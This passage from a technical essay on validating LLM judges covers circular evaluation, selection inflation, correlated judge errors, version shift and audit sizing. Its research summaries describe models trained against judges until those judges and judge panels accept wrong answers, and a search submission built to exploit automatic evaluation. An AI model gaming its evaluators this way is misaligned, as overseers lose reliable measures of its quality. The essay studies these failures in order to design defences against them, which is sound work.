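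| Notice periods | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

The firm can approve the tool for ordinary termination questions and reject it for notice periods without deciding whether the model is good at legal reasoning. Review cut the number of faulty memos by 97% for ordinary termination questions and by 65% for notice periods, so using one catch rate for both would have misled the firm here too.

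A successful replacement study doesn't validate the steps it replaced. The firm tested one tool, which has one benchmark score, so the study can't show whether tools with higher scores produce fewer faulty memos. That would take several tools, each with a benchmark score and a fault rate on the same requests. Testing the one tool on 400 requests doesn't help, because its benchmark score is the same for all of them. Likewise, a shop that tests only X's reviewed replies learns that X is good enough, but not whether the judge's scores predict how other bots will do after review.

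#### When replacement is cheaper

Replacement is usually less work when the team has only a few systems to choose from and can see the final outcome soon. In the X and Y example, checking 500 reviewed replies from each bot would measure the 3-point difference between the bots to within about 1.9 points. Staff have already reviewed those drafts, so the extra work is labelling the 1,000 finished replies. The shop then wouldn't have to assume anything about which faults survive review.

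A chain is attractive when the outcome is rare. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies reveal another customer's address, the shop would have to check about 30,000 replies and find none that do. It could instead plant such faults in a few hundred drafts and measure how many of them the staff catch. But it would then have to assume that real leaks are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is another form of the independence assumption.

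A chain can also save work when there are many versions to compare. If developers write 20 prompts a month, reviewing 500 replies for each would take 10,000 labels a month. The shop could use the judge's fault counts and a catch rate for each type of fault to narrow the 20 to two, then test those two directly.

For a team that can't run a study like the law firm's, Reynolds suggests checking a modest number of past cases, running the tool alongside normal work without using its output, and logging incidents. This evidence supports only a narrower, conditional approval, and the team should record rare failures and untested conditions as unresolved.

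### Is this already in Kane, or trivial?

Kane already asked evaluators to write down assumptions such as the one that two studies fit together. Reynolds largely accepts that the principle therefore adds nothing new, and says it doesn't fill a gap in Kane's theory. But he replies that Kane's advice about weak links in a chain presupposes that the links form a chain. With AI, different organizations often produce the studies, and someone assembles them into an argument later. The developer knows which version it tested, and the shop knows how its staff review drafts, but neither sees the whole argument.

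The critic is right about the theory. Reynolds adds a procedure for finding such assumptions. It should be judged by whether it helps people find more mistakes, and he offers no evidence on this yet. The law firm's results are invented, and he suggests that researchers compare evaluators' decisions with and without the audit. Trying the audit at least takes little effort, since filling in the five fields is mostly clerical work.

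Another objection is that the principle is trivial, because everyone knows that two studies have to match before you can combine them. Reynolds replies that matching isn't enough, citing the formula and a case where every field matches and the prediction still fails. This reply is convincing because, in the X and Y example, multiplying two correct numbers looks like ordinary arithmetic but reverses the ranking.

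A critic could also deny that there are two kinds of failure. If reviewers catch inventions more easily than omissions, the critic would say, "faulty draft" was too coarse an outcome, and recording the type of fault would have exposed a mismatch. The second failure would then be a case of the first, hidden by a record that lacked detail. Reynolds accepts that the classification depends on how much detail a team uses to describe its studies. He keeps the distinction because the two failures take different work to find. Anyone can find the first by comparing two records, but finding the second requires knowing what affects the outcome.

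That defence works, but it also limits what a team can conclude from a clean record. Once a failure has happened, the team can always add a field that would have caught it, but until then it has to guess which fields to add. In the X and Y example, only someone who knew that staff tend to overlook missing deadlines would have thought to record the type of fault.

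## Using the same judge at several points in a pipeline

A team can easily check whether two steps use the same judge, even though it can't foresee every way the steps depend on each other.

Suppose the shop's bot writes 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are faulty. The judge catches 160 of the faulty drafts and never flags a sound one, and the shop sends the 840 drafts that pass. At the end of the month, the same judge grades the sent replies. If it gives each reply the same verdict as before, it reports a failure rate of zero, because the shop has already removed every reply it would fail. The true rate is 40 in 840, or 4.8%. The filter worked well, since the rate was 20% without it, but the judge's reported rate doesn't measure that improvement.

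Many pipelines use the same judge, or closely related models, to filter the conversations a bot learns from, pick among the bot's drafts, and grade its replies for a report. This is circular evaluation, because the first two steps both favor replies that the judge overrates, which makes the judge's errors unusually common among the replies it grades for the report.

Some judges in a pipeline are easy to overlook. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that safety filters, scorers that choose which documents a model reads, and routers that assign questions to models all act as judges. None of the 49 studies they reviewed audited these components.

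### How much of a selected gain is real

Suppose the bot writes ten drafts and the shop sends the one with the highest score. The drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus an error, which also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to quality.

1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.
2. With normal distributions, the highest of ten values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft therefore scores 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 above the average draft.
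3. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winner is really 1.09 better than the average draft, and the other 1.09 is error.

In general, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. Animal breeders use the same rule to predict how much of a prize cow's advantage her calves will inherit.

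What the shop reports depends on who scores the winning draft:

| Score used for the report | Average reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| The score that selected the draft | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| A second judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| A second judge with unrelated errors | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The second judge also makes errors, but if they are unrelated to the first judge's, selecting drafts with the first judge doesn't favor those the second overrates. If the errors are related, part of the inflation remains. Rerunning the first judge or scoring more customers' drafts doesn't remove the inflation, because the same error repeats.

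The inflation can reverse a comparison. Suppose a cheaper bot's drafts are 1.5 worse on average than the old bot's replies. Picking the best of ten drafts narrows the gap to 0.41, but the scores used for the selection show the cheaper bot 0.68 ahead.

### Experiments that measured the inflation

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them itself. Hidden tests showed whether each program worked. With one program per problem, the judge passed about 47% and the tests passed 27%. When the judge picked from 16, it passed about 88% of its picks, but only 29% of the picks worked. Nearly all of the apparent gain was error, compared with half in the example above. A larger model from the same family, choosing from the same programs, still overstated the pass rate of its picks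 by 38 percentage points.

Zhou also trained a model on its own verdicts about school maths problems, which made it possible to test whether other judges would notice the damage. They mostly didn't:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

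If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the last three rows would have stayed roughly constant. Llama's results changed least, so using a judge from a different family helped here, but Gemma is also from a different family and accepted nearly everything.

Zhou used small models in a setting designed to expose the problem, and suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept it wrong about 80% of the time. When the model could reason, the judge overstated the model's accuracy by 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 points without reasoning. In a repeat with Gemma as both writer and judge, two of five runs showed no inflation.

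The most useful result is that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. When it was just told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 72%. A support judge could look up the refund deadline and write it down before reading the reply. This works only if the judge can do the task itself. The 1.7B judge, whose own programs mostly failed, overstated its picks slightly more when it had to write a solution first.

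Selection can inflate a score even when every verdict is correct. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test set. Fixed rules, rather than an LLM judge, marked the answers. The inflation came from which questions happened to be in the set. When the models reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

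The reported progress could be entirely false. When runs with 16 questions started from instructions that already worked well, the average reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't produce better final instructions. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that weren't used in the selection removed the average bias, though a single run's estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

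A pipeline with an LLM judge can have both problems. Testing on new questions removes the advantage of instructions that happened to suit the old ones, but a style that the judge overrates still scores well.

### Search engines with a judge inside

The clearest evidence about circular evaluation comes from research on search, because ranking documents and judging their relevance are nearly the same task. A search system typically finds candidate documents and then re-sorts them by relevance, and a language model can do the re-sorting. Evaluators grade the documents for relevance and calculate NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents come first.

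*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* used relevance labels from Umbrela, an LLM judge, to re-sort the results of 60 systems submitted in 2024 to TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search. It then graded the re-sorted results with both Umbrela's labels and human ones. Re-sorting improved the results according to the human labels, but it also made Umbrela a bad evaluator of these systems. Before re-sorting, Umbrela and people ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.84. Afterwards, τ was 0.63. Among the top 20 systems it was 0.44, which means the two rankings disagreed about the order of more than one pair in four. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

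This case is extreme because the same labels were used to sort the documents and to grade them. A system that ran a similar judge would get somewhat different labels. Re-sorting also makes the systems more alike, which would lower τ even with an independent judge. Neither point explains why the results were near-perfect under the judge's labels but not under human ones.

The effect has also occurred outside simulations. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes a TREC submission that one team built to exploit the automatic evaluation. It ranked 5th under that evaluation and 28th under human assessment.

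*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* also tested directly whether LLM judges favor LLM-based rankings. Its main comparison, on queries from 2019, included an "oracle" that sorted the documents by their human labels:

| Ranking | NDCG with human labels | NDCG with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Re-sorted by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

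The oracle scores highest on human labels, while the LLM ranker scores highest on the judge's labels, which the study interprets as a strong bias towards LLM rankers. But the oracle's score on human labels is also circular, because the same labels were used to rank the documents and to grade the ranking. Keyword search used neither set of labels, and the LLM ranker scored 0.24 higher than keyword search whether people or the judge did the grading. So the table doesn't show that the judge favors LLM rankers in general.

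A narrower comparison is more convincing. The Gemini judge rated the Gemini ranker significantly above a similar ranker built on FLAN-UL2 on both the 2019 and 2020 queries. Under human judgments, the difference wasn't significant in either year. The judge didn't prefer passages that a Gemini model had rewritten, so a preference for Gemini's writing style probably isn't the cause. The judge and the Gemini ranker may make similar mistakes about relevance.

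#### How a good judge can stop working

The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this could affect a whole field. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people on current systems. Many developers then add the judge to their own systems because they find it improves them. The judge now grades systems that share its errors, and leaderboard rank increasingly depends on agreement with the judge. The original agreement study was sound, but it tested systems built without the judge, and few people still build those.

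According to the same account, the usual safeguards fail because developers can copy anything in the evaluator into the system. Zhou's experiments support this for panels of judges. Zhou trained a model against three judges from different families, all of which had to agree. The panel then accepted 73% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41% before training. A larger judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

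Developers can train a model to predict human ratings, so this account is slightly too strong in saying that human judgment is the one thing they can't build in. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* also warns that LLMs can sometimes guess labels that evaluators meant to keep secret. Having people label the outputs after the system has produced them protects the evaluation. Where a task has a definite answer, a hidden program test can provide the same protection.

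*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* proposes several cheaper precautions: reserving one model family for grading, excluding the vote of any judge related to the system, and keeping the judge's identity and prompt from developers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for grading generated reports, held up in a test for circularity when it combined a different model family with questions tied to source documents.

Human raters can also make the evaluation circular, because those who see an LLM's label before giving their own tend to agree with it, even when it is clearly wrong. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests planting wrong labels to check whether raters are paying attention, but hiding the judge's labels from them is simpler.

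Reserving a model for the final grading isn't enough if a related model helped make the training data. Li, who showed that judges favor "student" models, counts three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the data. They can be the same model, one can derive from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The shop should therefore ask its bot's supplier which model runs the bot and which models wrote and filtered the training conversations.

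### Judges in sequence

Pipelines also run judges in sequence. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 61% of items (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), and at least one is wrong on the other 39%.

The healthcare review by Li and colleagues works this out for three GPT-4 judges that check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. It then states that correlation between the judges' errors increases the 39%. This is backwards. With two judges, the chance that at least one is wrong is

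15% + 15% − chance that both are wrong

Positive correlation means that the judges are wrong together more often, so it makes the last term larger and the total smaller. The review's own formula for three judges gives 19% at its assumed correlation of 0.6. That formula is an approximation, and the true figure has to lie between 20% and 25%:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Judges always err together |
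|---|---|---|---|
| At least one judge wrong | 39% | 20% to 25% | 15% |
| All three wrong | 0.3% | 5% to 10% | 15% |

The second row shows why correlation is dangerous. Suppose the three judges all look for the same fault and a summary goes out only if all of them pass it, so a faulty summary gets through only when all three miss the fault. If each judge independently misses 15% of faults, about 1 fault in 300 gets through. If the correlation between each pair of judges' misses is 0.6, between 1 in 21 and 1 in 10 get through.

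The first row applies when the judges check different things, as in the review's example. In that case, correlated errors leave more summaries with three correct verdicts than independent errors would. The review is right that shared errors weaken a majority vote, as when a panel ranks systems.

The inputs are also rough. The 85% comes from intraclass correlations, which aren't accuracy rates. The 0.6 comes from a finding that models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, which isn't the correlation between their errors. The 39% is therefore an illustration. It counts all wrong verdicts, including false alarms, so it isn't the share of summaries that contain a mistake.

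Three judges from two model families accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of Zhou's programs that didn't work. If the judges' errors were independent, about 7% of those programs would have passed all three. The measured figure was 16%, so a team that multiplied the three rates would expect fewer than half of the failures that get through.

### When reuse does no harm

Using one judge throughout saves work, because a team has to write and test only one prompt. It also keeps the meaning of "faulty" the same at every step. If a team filters with one definition and reports with another, the score may change only because the definition did. Using a judge as a component can also produce real gains, as the re-sorted search results showed.

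Reusing a judge is harmless if its scores guide the work and something else measures the result. Canva, a design software company, used LLM-generated search tests to reject bad changes to its search engine early. The search engine contained no LLM, and Canva still tested the remaining changes live with users. Nubank also used its judge only to choose which changes to test live.

Inflation is also limited when most answers are correct because, as Zhou points out, a judge can't overstate the share of correct answers by more than the share that are wrong. If 98% of the shop's replies are correct, the reported figure can be at most 2 points too high. That may be acceptable for a report on overall quality, but not for one on how many customers received a false promise. The judge's own score can't establish the 98%, so the shop also needs outside evidence for it.

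Comparing two bots that went through the same selection is safer than comparing a selected bot with an unselected one, because selection inflates both scores rather than just one. But the inflation is equal only if the judge's errors vary equally among each bot's drafts. A bot that writes in many styles gives the judge more chances to pick a draft it overrates.

In every other case, the shop needs some fresh labels on the replies it sent. Labeling a random 200 of the 840 replies in the opening example would put the failure rate at about 4.8%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Prediction-powered inference would still be valid there, but it wouldn't narrow the margin, because the judge gave all 840 replies the same label and so its labels can't help distinguish faulty replies from good ones.

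## Recording what was validated and when to check again

Staff labels are evidence about one judge, used in one way, on replies from one period. Six months later, the shop may have a new bot, a newer judge model and a new use for the scores, and people may remember only that the judge "was validated at 90%".

### What a validation covers

*Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a validation applies to a complete instrument: the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the decoding settings (such as temperature) and the threshold (the score at which the verdict changes). The threshold is probably the easiest of these to change without anyone thinking of the result as a new judge.

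Judges A and B from the first example could be a single model that scores replies from 1 to 10. If the shop flags replies that score below 4, the judge catches 100 of the 200 faulty replies and flags no sound ones, like B. If it flags replies below 6, the judge catches 150 and wrongly flags 50, like A. Agreement with staff is 90% either way. The staff labels give the shop some grounds for putting a warning on an employee's record when the threshold is 4, since none of the 100 flags was wrong, but a good reason not to when it is 6, since a quarter of the flags are wrong.

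*Dear Algo* describes a judge that grades posts on Threads, Meta's social network, as irrelevant, partly relevant or relevant to a user's request, such as "more NBA news". Wang and colleagues tested a strict rule that accepts only posts graded relevant. Human raters who hadn't seen the grades called 84 of 89 accepted posts relevant, or 94%. When weighted to match all 48,876 logged posts, the paper's counts imply that the rule misses about a quarter of relevant posts. Accepting partly relevant posts too would reduce that to about 1%, but only about 85% of accepted posts would be relevant, so the 94% is evidence for the strict rule only.

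In another test, Wang and colleagues counted posts with a judge score of at least 0.8. They hadn't set that threshold from human labels, so they sensibly called these posts "judge-qualified" and didn't apply the 94% figure to them. That figure also depends on how they combined the ratings, which agreed only weakly (kappa 0.25). Two other methods gave 86% and 88%. Meta keeps the model version and prompt secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a later judge on Threads is the one the raters checked.

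### Relying on someone else's validation

Many teams never run their own validation. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues observe that people often assume earlier studies have validated LLM judges and that the results transfer to new tasks.

In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) counted how often authors check their own labels in the neighbouring field of routing questions between models. A router decides, for example, whether a cheaper model can handle a question or a stronger one should take over. Researchers often evaluate these decisions against labels that are easy to produce, such as a keyword match or a judge's verdict.

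Weon and Kang ran six fixed searches for papers from 2023 onwards and found 178. From the abstracts, they kept 125 that made a decision for each query and evaluated it against a label. They read a random 40 of these in full and found 38 in scope. In three of those 38 (7.9%, 95% interval 2.7% to 20.8%), the authors had checked their label against what it was supposed to represent.

The other 35 may have relied on an earlier validation or had none, and some may have run a check without reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often a check would have failed, and papers on routing may differ from papers on LLM judges in general. Still, the top of the interval is only about one paper in five.

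Weon and Kang's data show that a judge validated for one decision can be unreliable for another. Their judge decided whether each of two models had refused a request, and it agreed well with people, with kappas of 0.93 for one model and 0.72 for the other. But they needed to know when only one model refused. On 109 prompts, people found 3 such cases and the judge found 17, for a kappa of 0.27, so citing the 0.93 as validation for this comparison would have been badly misleading. The judge had made 14 mistakes on single responses, and each one created a false difference between the models.

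### A record that fits on one page

*LLJ Cards* proposes five cards with 45 questions in total:

- Context: the task, the audience and the known risks.
- Evaluation criteria: what the team wants to measure, how it chose the criteria and what they leave out.
- Prototyping: which models and prompts the team tried, and why it stopped.
- Pipeline: the final model, its version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the full prompt and how the output becomes a score.
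- Evaluation: how the team tested the judge, what harm a wrong result could do, and how often the team will test again.

The date of access matters because a provider can update a hosted model without notice.

A team that answered all 45 questions would make its study much easier to repeat. But Chehbouni and colleagues include no completed card and no evidence that completing one improves evaluations. They ask about limitations and about harm from acting on the scores, but they don't directly ask for a list of decisions the evidence doesn't support, which is what a manager about to use the judge needs most.

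A shorter record can go in front of the cards. Reynolds's five fields help a team check whether two studies fit together, while this record helps someone decide whether one study covers what they want to do. Here is one for judge A, with invented figures:

| | Support-reply judge |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Model snapshot of 12 August, prompt 7, refund rubric 3, scores from 1 to 10, temperature 0, "faulty" below 6 |
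| Use supported | Estimating the monthly share of faulty refund replies, corrected with the error rates below |
| Population | The current bot's 40,000 English replies to refund questions in September |
| Labels | 1,000 random replies, none used to write the prompt; one employee labelled each, and three labelled a random 200; "faulty" means the reply breaks the refund policy |
| Result for that use | Sensitivity 0.75 (margin 0.06), specificity 0.94 (margin 0.02); September's failure rate 20.5% (margin 2 points) |
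| Uses not supported | Blocking replies automatically (a quarter of flags are wrong); comparing bots (no labels on another bot); choosing between drafts, training, or releasing without a live test (none tested) |
| Expiry | 31 March, or as soon as the instrument, the bot, the refund policy or the customers change |

The result is an estimate of the failure rate because that is what the shop uses the judge for. If that row gave a 90% agreement figure instead, people would be tempted to apply it to everything in the row below.

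### Why error rates may not carry over to another agent

The record covers only the current bot. This limit especially matters for agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as finding an order, checking the policy and issuing the refund. A judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that a judge's error rates measured on one agent can be wrong for another simply because the agents produce different kinds of transcript, even if the judge has no bias towards either. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents that measured sensitivity, the share of successful runs a judge marked as successful. Three judges had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of transcripts, but 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis, and they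 caution that length alone may not cause the drop.

Suppose a judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on short transcripts and 0.50 on long ones, and its specificity is 0.90 on both. The shop measures the judge's error rates on agent P and reuses them for agent Q, which tends to take more steps.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 70% |
| Successes with short transcripts | 75% | 25% |
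| Judge's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Share the judge passes | 52% | 45% |
| Corrected with P's error rates | 60% | 50% |

Q is 10 points better but appears 10 points worse. With more and more data, the corrected rate settles at the true rate plus a bias:

bias = [true rate × (agent's sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (old specificity − agent's specificity)] / *J*

The old values and *J* (Youden's index) come from the calibration sample. For Q, the bias is 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.8)/0.7, or −20 points. Two agents swap places in the ranking when the difference between their biases outweighs the true gap between them. Taking the majority of three judge runs wouldn't help here. If the runs were independent, sensitivity would rise to 0.97 on short transcripts and stay at 0.50 on long ones, and the bias would still be −20 points.

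Ameur and colleagues disclose that Claude drafted the proof sketches, which they say they checked. Readers can derive the bias above by hand by calculating the share the judge passes from its sensitivity and specificity on the agent, correcting that share with the old sensitivity and specificity, and subtracting the true rate. The result also matches the earlier formula for the measured gain between two bots, divided by *J*.

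#### Random audits

A team could measure separate error rates for each kind of transcript, but would need many labels. In a simulation with 48 kinds, 600 labels gave enough data only for kinds that together made up 21% of the new agent's transcripts. Even with 4,800 labels, the estimated success rate was off by about 8 points on average.

Ameur and colleagues recommend auditing each agent instead. People label a random share of its transcripts, say 12%. The team then predicts the human label for every transcript from the judge's verdict and features such as length. The prediction for a transcript must not use that transcript's own human label. Finally, the team uses the audited labels to correct the predictions, as researchers do with judge labels in a regression, and averages the results.

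In the same simulation, the audited estimates were off by only about 2 points. In another, with four agents, borrowed error rates produced biases of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, while the audited estimates had biases below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues didn't test live judges on real agents or report how many transcripts the 12% represents, so the simulations don't show which method needs fewer labels. They do suggest that a plain random audit is good enough, since its variance was only about 8% higher than with the best possible choice of what to audit.

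#### Looking at the results as they arrive

Audit labels arrive gradually, and a team may keep checking the interval until it looks decisive. An ordinary 95% interval isn't designed for repeated checks. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated it after every task in 200 simulated runs of 3,000 tasks, it contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs.

They use a confidence sequence instead, which works like a series of bets. For each possible success rate, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that this rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The team discards every rate against which the gambler has reached £20, and the remaining rates form the interval. In 99.5% of simulated runs, this interval contained the true rate for the whole run, although it was wider.

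The proof requires fair bets and a gambler who never goes into debt. Random audits with known probabilities make the bets fair, and capping the size of each bet prevents debt. The proof also assumes that the agent stays the same and that its tasks are independent draws from the same population, so the team has to start a new sequence after an update to the agent. The method accounts for frequent checks, but it isn't designed to detect drift.

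### What happens when the judge model changes

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how updating a judge can affect its scores by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The score changes below are in standard deviations, and the last column gives the gap between the scores of sound and flawed proposals in a smaller test set.

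| Update | Change in average score | Turnover in the top 30% | Gap between sound and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 (possibly zero) | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Some of the turnover is noise, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6 and wouldn't repeat every score exactly. Even so, the results show that newer judges aren't always stricter, contrary to a common belief. Two of the updates were better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, but a threshold chosen for the old scores could still accept a different share of proposals when applied to the new ones.

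The Mistral update was much worse. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so its top 30% was largely arbitrary. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed anything wrong. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem didn't occur when the same model judged code reviews. A team therefore can't rely on another team's experience with an update.

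Zhang and Yang propose about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of items before a team adopts a new version of a judge. If the new version gives nearly every item the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If the order of the items changes more than it does between repeated runs of one version, the team should rescore everything it wants to compare. If only the average has moved, the team can recalibrate. Zhang and Yang set the exact cut-offs after seeing much of their data, though the rule then gave the expected diagnosis for two later updates. The fixed set should include ordinary cases, because Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the specially built set but 0.11 on the wider pool.

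The shop can do better than this because it has 1,000 labelled replies. Suppose it runs a new judge version on them, and the new version catches 165 of the 200 faults but wrongly flags 95 sound replies. Agreement drops only from 90% to 87%, but the reported failure rate rises from 20% to 26% on the same replies. A shop that takes its bot offline at 25% would then do so only because the judge was updated.

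Rescoring stored replies also helps explain a rise in the reported rate. If the new scores differ from the originals by more than the judge's usual noise, the judge has changed. If they don't, the cause is probably a change in the bot or the customers' questions. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for distinguishing these causes and tests it by switching to a smaller judge model and making the scoring prompt harsher.

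### When to collect new labels, and how many

A judge can also become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard as the cases it sees change. Suppose the shop shortens its refund deadline from 30 days to 14 and forgets to update the judge's prompt. The judge will pass replies that state the old deadline, and rescoring stored replies won't reveal the problem.

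| Event | Example | What to label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge update | A new model, prompt or threshold | Run the new judge on the held-back labelled replies first; label new ones if those are out of date or someone has used them to adjust the judge |
| New kind of system | An agent that issues refunds itself | A random sample of its transcripts |
| New population | Customers in Germany, or a new refund policy | A random sample of the new conversations |
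| Higher-stakes use | Blocking replies instead of counting faults | Enough flagged and passed replies to estimate both kinds of mistake |

The size of the recheck should depend on the decision. For a failure rate estimated by prediction-powered inference, with many judge labels, the number of random human labels needed is about

*n* = 3.84 × share of replies on which judge and staff disagree / margin²

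The share of replies on which the judge and staff disagree comes from the record, and here it is 10%. Suppose the shop expects a failure rate of about 20% and would take the bot offline at 25%. A margin of 5 points needs about 154 labels, but if the true rate is 20%, the interval would exclude 25% only half the time. A margin of 3.5 points needs about 315 labels and would raise that to about 80% of the time. If the judge and staff disagree on more than 10% of the first hundred replies, the shop should recalculate *n* with the higher share.

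A filter needs a different calculation because its value depends on the faults it catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.60, the shop needs about 70 faulty replies, or roughly 350 randomly sampled replies if a fifth are faulty.

The old labels may already be enough to reject a higher-stakes use. Suppose the shop wants to send replies without a human check whenever the judge passes them, and will tolerate faults in at most 1% of those replies. To support this plan, it would need about 300 passed replies with no faults. But judge A passed 800 of the 1,000 labelled replies, and 50 of those 800 (about 6%) were faulty, so the shop can reject the plan without labelling anything new.
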